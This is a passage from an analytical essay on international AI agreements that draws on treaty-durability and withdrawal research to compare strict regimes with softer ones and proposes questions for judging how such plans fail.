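Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 agreements between the United States and other states or international organisations from 1982 to 2012. About 20 per cent went out of force, after 7.3 years on average. The legal form mattered a great deal. Treaties, which need two-thirds of the Senate, outlasted executive agreements, which do not. For a typical agreement, the estimated chance of ending within the period was about 14 per cent for a treaty and 40 per cent for an executive agreement. (Nyarko also gives 0.15 and 0.5, but these are cumulative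 hazards, which run a little higher than the probabilities they correspond to.)

If we spread those chances evenly over the 30 years, a treaty has about a 5 per cent chance of ending in its first ten years and an executive agreement about 16 per cent. Plan X beats plan Y at either figure, but Y beats X at the 50 per cent that Plan A suggests. The ranking therefore depends on which agreements an AI deal would resemble.

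An AI deal would probably be less durable than most of Nyarko's agreements, which include deals on double taxation and the return of stolen vehicles that hardly anyone gains much by breaking. The difference in durability between the two legal forms may not hold for AI either. Nyarko argues that a president who takes an agreement through the Senate is signalling commitment, so the treaties may have lasted partly because presidents chose that route for promises they meant to keep. Forcing a doubtful AI deal through the same procedure might not make it last.

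Withdrawal counts also make international law look sturdy. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, found 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and only 572 cases of a state leaving while others stayed bound, or about one for every 130 ratifications. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. The longer period cannot explain a gap that large, so the two probably define withdrawal differently. The second count also shows that states leave security agreements less often than economic or environmental ones. Leaving a treaty is often routine, and some of the states most likely to do it, such as Canada and Sweden, are among the most committed to cooperation.

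The United States withdraws support from agreements and organisations more often than its reputation as a founder of institutions would suggest. *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945, and they are not confined to recent years or to presidents who disliked cooperation.

One departure rarely destroys an organisation, however. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, concludes that the danger grows with the share of members who leave. Organisations that lose the dominant power in their region tend to survive, and many of those powers later rejoin. This is encouraging for a regime with many members, like Open Skies, but has little bearing on an agreement between two countries, where one departure removes half the members.

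Arms control has a worse recent record than these totals imply. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs rivals who have a great deal to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. That could describe the United States and China in a few years, though each can also use satellites and spies to look for cheating.

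New START shows why failures are hard to count. The treaty was in force for 15 years, the longest its text allowed, so a database would record it as having run its full term. But its inspections stopped for good after about nine years. Estimates of q based on formal end dates will therefore be too low for anyone who cares about inspections.

The treaty's expiry also tests the hope that a lapsed agreement clears the way for a better one. When the limits ended, Washington wanted a new and improved treaty, Liang (2026) reported in March in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. According to the Arms Control Association, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but were still not negotiating limits. Someone who thinks failure would lead to a better deal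 should give that deal a probability and a date, and include both in F.

### Softer exits and the chance of collapse

Plan Y's good fallback might be the reason it fails, because more governments will leave a plan if leaving does them little harm. Suppose X fails 50 per cent of the time and Y, being easier to abandon, fails 60 per cent. Both are then worth 0.50, so Y loses its advantage. In general, Y is better only if its chance of failure is below 1.8 times X's chance, minus 0.30.

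| If X fails | Y is better if it fails less than |
|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 6% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 96% |

A government can therefore accept a good deal of extra risk to get a softer exit when collapse is likely, but little when it is unlikely.

Some evidence supports the worry. Many treaties that protect foreign investors contain a survival clause, which protects existing investments for five to 20 years after one party ends the treaty. Negotiators added these clauses to make leaving pointless. But *Strategized Exit* (Wu, 2024) found that, among 473 such treaties, governments were more likely to end a treaty on their own when its survival clause was longer. Wu argues that ending the treaty becomes a bargaining move. Existing investors keep their protection, so little changes at first, but the partner country worries about its future investors and agrees to talk. Indonesia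 ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, which started a ten-year survival period, and the two signed a new treaty in 2018.

This is a correlation, and the Indonesian case ended well. A similar move in an AI agreement would be far more dangerous, because a country that expected its rival to resume training could not spend two years negotiating. Singapore could do so because nothing urgent depended on the result.

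There is also a long-standing argument that easy exits make agreements possible. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares negotiating exit terms to discussing divorce before a wedding, but governments do it routinely. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found withdrawal clauses to be pervasive. An escape clause is milder, since it lets a party suspend one commitment for a time without leaving, much as the escalator clause of 1936 did for battleship sizes. In 2001 the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued, about trade agreements, that governments cannot foresee the domestic pressures they will face, so without an escape clause they will refuse to sign or will break the agreement outright when the pressure comes. Using the clause must carry some penalty, or everyone will use it constantly.

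Notice periods are the part of this theory that researchers have tested most directly. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 86 agreements and found that longer notice periods were more common where parties had more reason to cheat. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) used data on 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. A long notice period protects a member from being surprised by the others, while still allowing it to leave. By that reasoning, an AI agreement among wary rivals should have a longer notice period than the four months Finke recommends, unless outsiders were the main concern.

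Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer exit terms they have signed before. They attribute this partly to officials approving of what they already know. A clause requiring a departing country to surrender its chips would be unfamiliar to every foreign ministry, and that alone is a reason to expect trouble.

The bigger effect of a soft exit may be on whether governments adopt the regime at all. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of adopting X and a 10 per cent chance of adopting Y, and that either plan is worth 0.50 once adopted, while having no regime is worth 0.20. Proposing X is worth 0.215 and proposing Y is worth 0.23, so Y gives twice the gain over no regime even though the plans are equally good once adopted. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* adds that states may lower the cost of leaving to win over a rising power, and that weak agreements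 often grow stricter later. But a loose AI agreement might not have time to grow stricter.

Leaving a treaty always has some consequences, even when its text allows withdrawal. Schmidt found that the other members of a treaty ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with a departing state over the next seven years. States outside the treaty did not react this way. When France left a NATO agreement on foreign troops in 1966, its allies were angry even though they had expected it. A 7.9 per cent fall in new agreements would not stop a government that thought superintelligence was within reach.

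Designers can soften the consequences of a regime's failure without making it easier to leave, because the people who benefit from the softer landing can be different from those who leave. The remaining members of Open Skies kept their flights, while the countries that left lost the images. The concrete in the Arak reactor improved the world after the Iran deal without making it more attractive for Iran or the United States to abandon the deal. Measures like these raise F for everyone while leaving q about where it was. By contrast, a promise that every party may race as soon as one does lowers F in an attempt to lower q.

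### When disaster is the default

Davidson acknowledged in the essay for Forethought that someone who thinks uncontrolled AI development will almost certainly end in catastrophe may see little point in worrying about F. The next table illustrates this with invented values for plans of the same two types. It covers Davidson's default risks of 99 and 10 per cent, with the earlier example in between.

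| Default risk of catastrophe | X if it holds / fails | Y if it holds / fails | Y beats X when collapse is likelier than | X is worse than no regime when collapse is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.95 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.05 | 75% | 99% |
| 80% | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.30 | 37.5% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.97 / 0.60 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 6% | 19% |

In the top row, the strict plan is the right choice unless it will probably fail. In the bottom row it adds little, because things would probably have gone well anyway, and its overhang can do great harm. A one-in-five chance of collapse would make it worse than doing nothing there.

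The pessimist's argument is correct if failure returns the world to the default. But Y's F could be well above the default if several years under a regime would leave behind safety research that greatly improved the odds. With a 99 per cent default risk and an F of 0.30 for Y, the break-even falls from 75 per cent to 33 per cent. Pessimists therefore also have reason to care about F, since a 0.30 chance after failure is much better than a 0.01 chance.

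Most people are unsure which row applies. Someone who gave equal weight to the top and bottom rows would choose Y once the chance of collapse passed about 33 per cent, which is close to the threshold in the middle row.

### Guesses and robust decision making

Every number so far is invented, and real estimates would be guesses. Mengesha argues that people who insist on a forecast before making policy may fail to agree on one and do nothing, or may agree and be unprepared when it turns out wrong. Waiting for better numbers also has drawbacks. In experiments based on climate policy, players who didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay contributed too little to avoid it, even when they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

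Robust decision making starts from the plans instead of the forecast. Analysts test each plan in hundreds of plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and then change it or choose one that does tolerably well in most of the futures. A very small version, with 36 futures, can be done by hand. The values of X and Y on success stay at 0.95 and 0.80. X's F is 0, 0.10 or 0.20, Y's is 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40, and both plans have the same chance of collapse, which takes four values.

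| Chance of collapse | Futures in which Y beats X |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 9 |
| 30% | 1 of 9 |
| 50% | 6 of 9 |
| 70% | 8 of 9 |

X wins in 21 of the 36 futures and Y in 15. But Y is never more than 0.135 behind, while X is up to 0.235 behind. A government that strongly wanted to avoid large mistakes might still choose Y.

The totals deserve little weight, because the choice of futures can determine which plan wins. I could change them by adding a row for 90 per cent or leaving out the one for 10. The pattern is more useful. It shows that the chance of collapse matters more here than the exact values of F, and that almost all the disagreement is over chances between 30 and 50 per cent. Research on whether an agreement's chance of collapse is nearer 30 or 50 per cent would therefore be more valuable than a more precise estimate of what would be left if X failed.

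The method also encourages plans that change over time. Mengesha wants policies to name outside warning signs and the steps that will follow when they appear. Two governments could begin with the plan whose failure would do less harm and move to the stricter one after, say, three years without a refused inspection. Changing plans takes time and agreement, so this works only if the warning signs come well before the danger.

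### Packages that do harm in pieces

The formula treats a plan as something that either holds or fails, but regimes usually lose some parts and keep others. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others may make things worse. The usual illustration is a polluting monopoly, which produces too little because it is a monopoly and too much because it pollutes, so the two problems partly offset each other. Breaking up the monopoly without reducing the pollution can leave society worse off, because output and pollution both rise.

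AI plans contain similar pairs. For example, a package might have inspectors check chips, companies publish their research, and governments let the stock of chips grow. The effects in this table are judgments based on how the parts of Plan A depend on one another.

| Part that fails | What the remaining parts do |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Published research helps hidden projects, and a cheat can use a much larger stock of chips |
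| Publication | Inspectors still count chips, but few outsiders can judge whether the models are safe |
| Growth in chips | Inspection and publication still work, though developers have less compute for safer methods |

Losing inspection makes the other two parts dangerous instead of beneficial, while losing the growth in chips does little damage. An average F for "partial collapse" would hide this difference. Three parts can fail in seven combinations and ten parts in 1,023, which is too many to work through. It is more practical to look for parts that are safe only because of another part.

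Designers can then write the dependence into the agreement. For example, the parties could permit new chips only in years when both governments had tested the shutdown system and found that it worked. If the tests stopped, no new chips would be allowed. A failure has to suspend a permission rather than lift a restraint, because lifting a restraint would set off other failures, as happened when Japan's notice ended the naval limits for all five powers.

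A government losing the race in chips could abuse such links by spoiling a test to stop its rival from building more. Its own growth would stop too, which would limit the damage, but a government with plenty of chips in reserve might accept that.

The theory also applies to advice to take whatever part of a plan is politically possible. Some parts are useful alone, such as a legal right of entry for outside evaluators, which would help with or without a slowdown. But if a government adopted Plan A's growth in chips because industry liked it, and postponed the inspections, it would have chosen the part that most depends on the others.

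### Questions to put to a plan

1. What are the likeliest ways for the plan to fail, and what would each leave behind a year later?
2. Does any of them leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried?
3. At what chance of collapse would the next-best plan be better, and is the real chance plausibly above or below that?
4. Does failure become more or less harmful with each year that the plan lasts?
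5. Who would notice a breach, and would they still have time to act?
6. What does a country lose by leaving, and what do the others keep?
7. Which parts are safe only while another part works, and what stops them if it doesn't?
8. What would make its supporters switch to a different plan, and who would have the power to do it?
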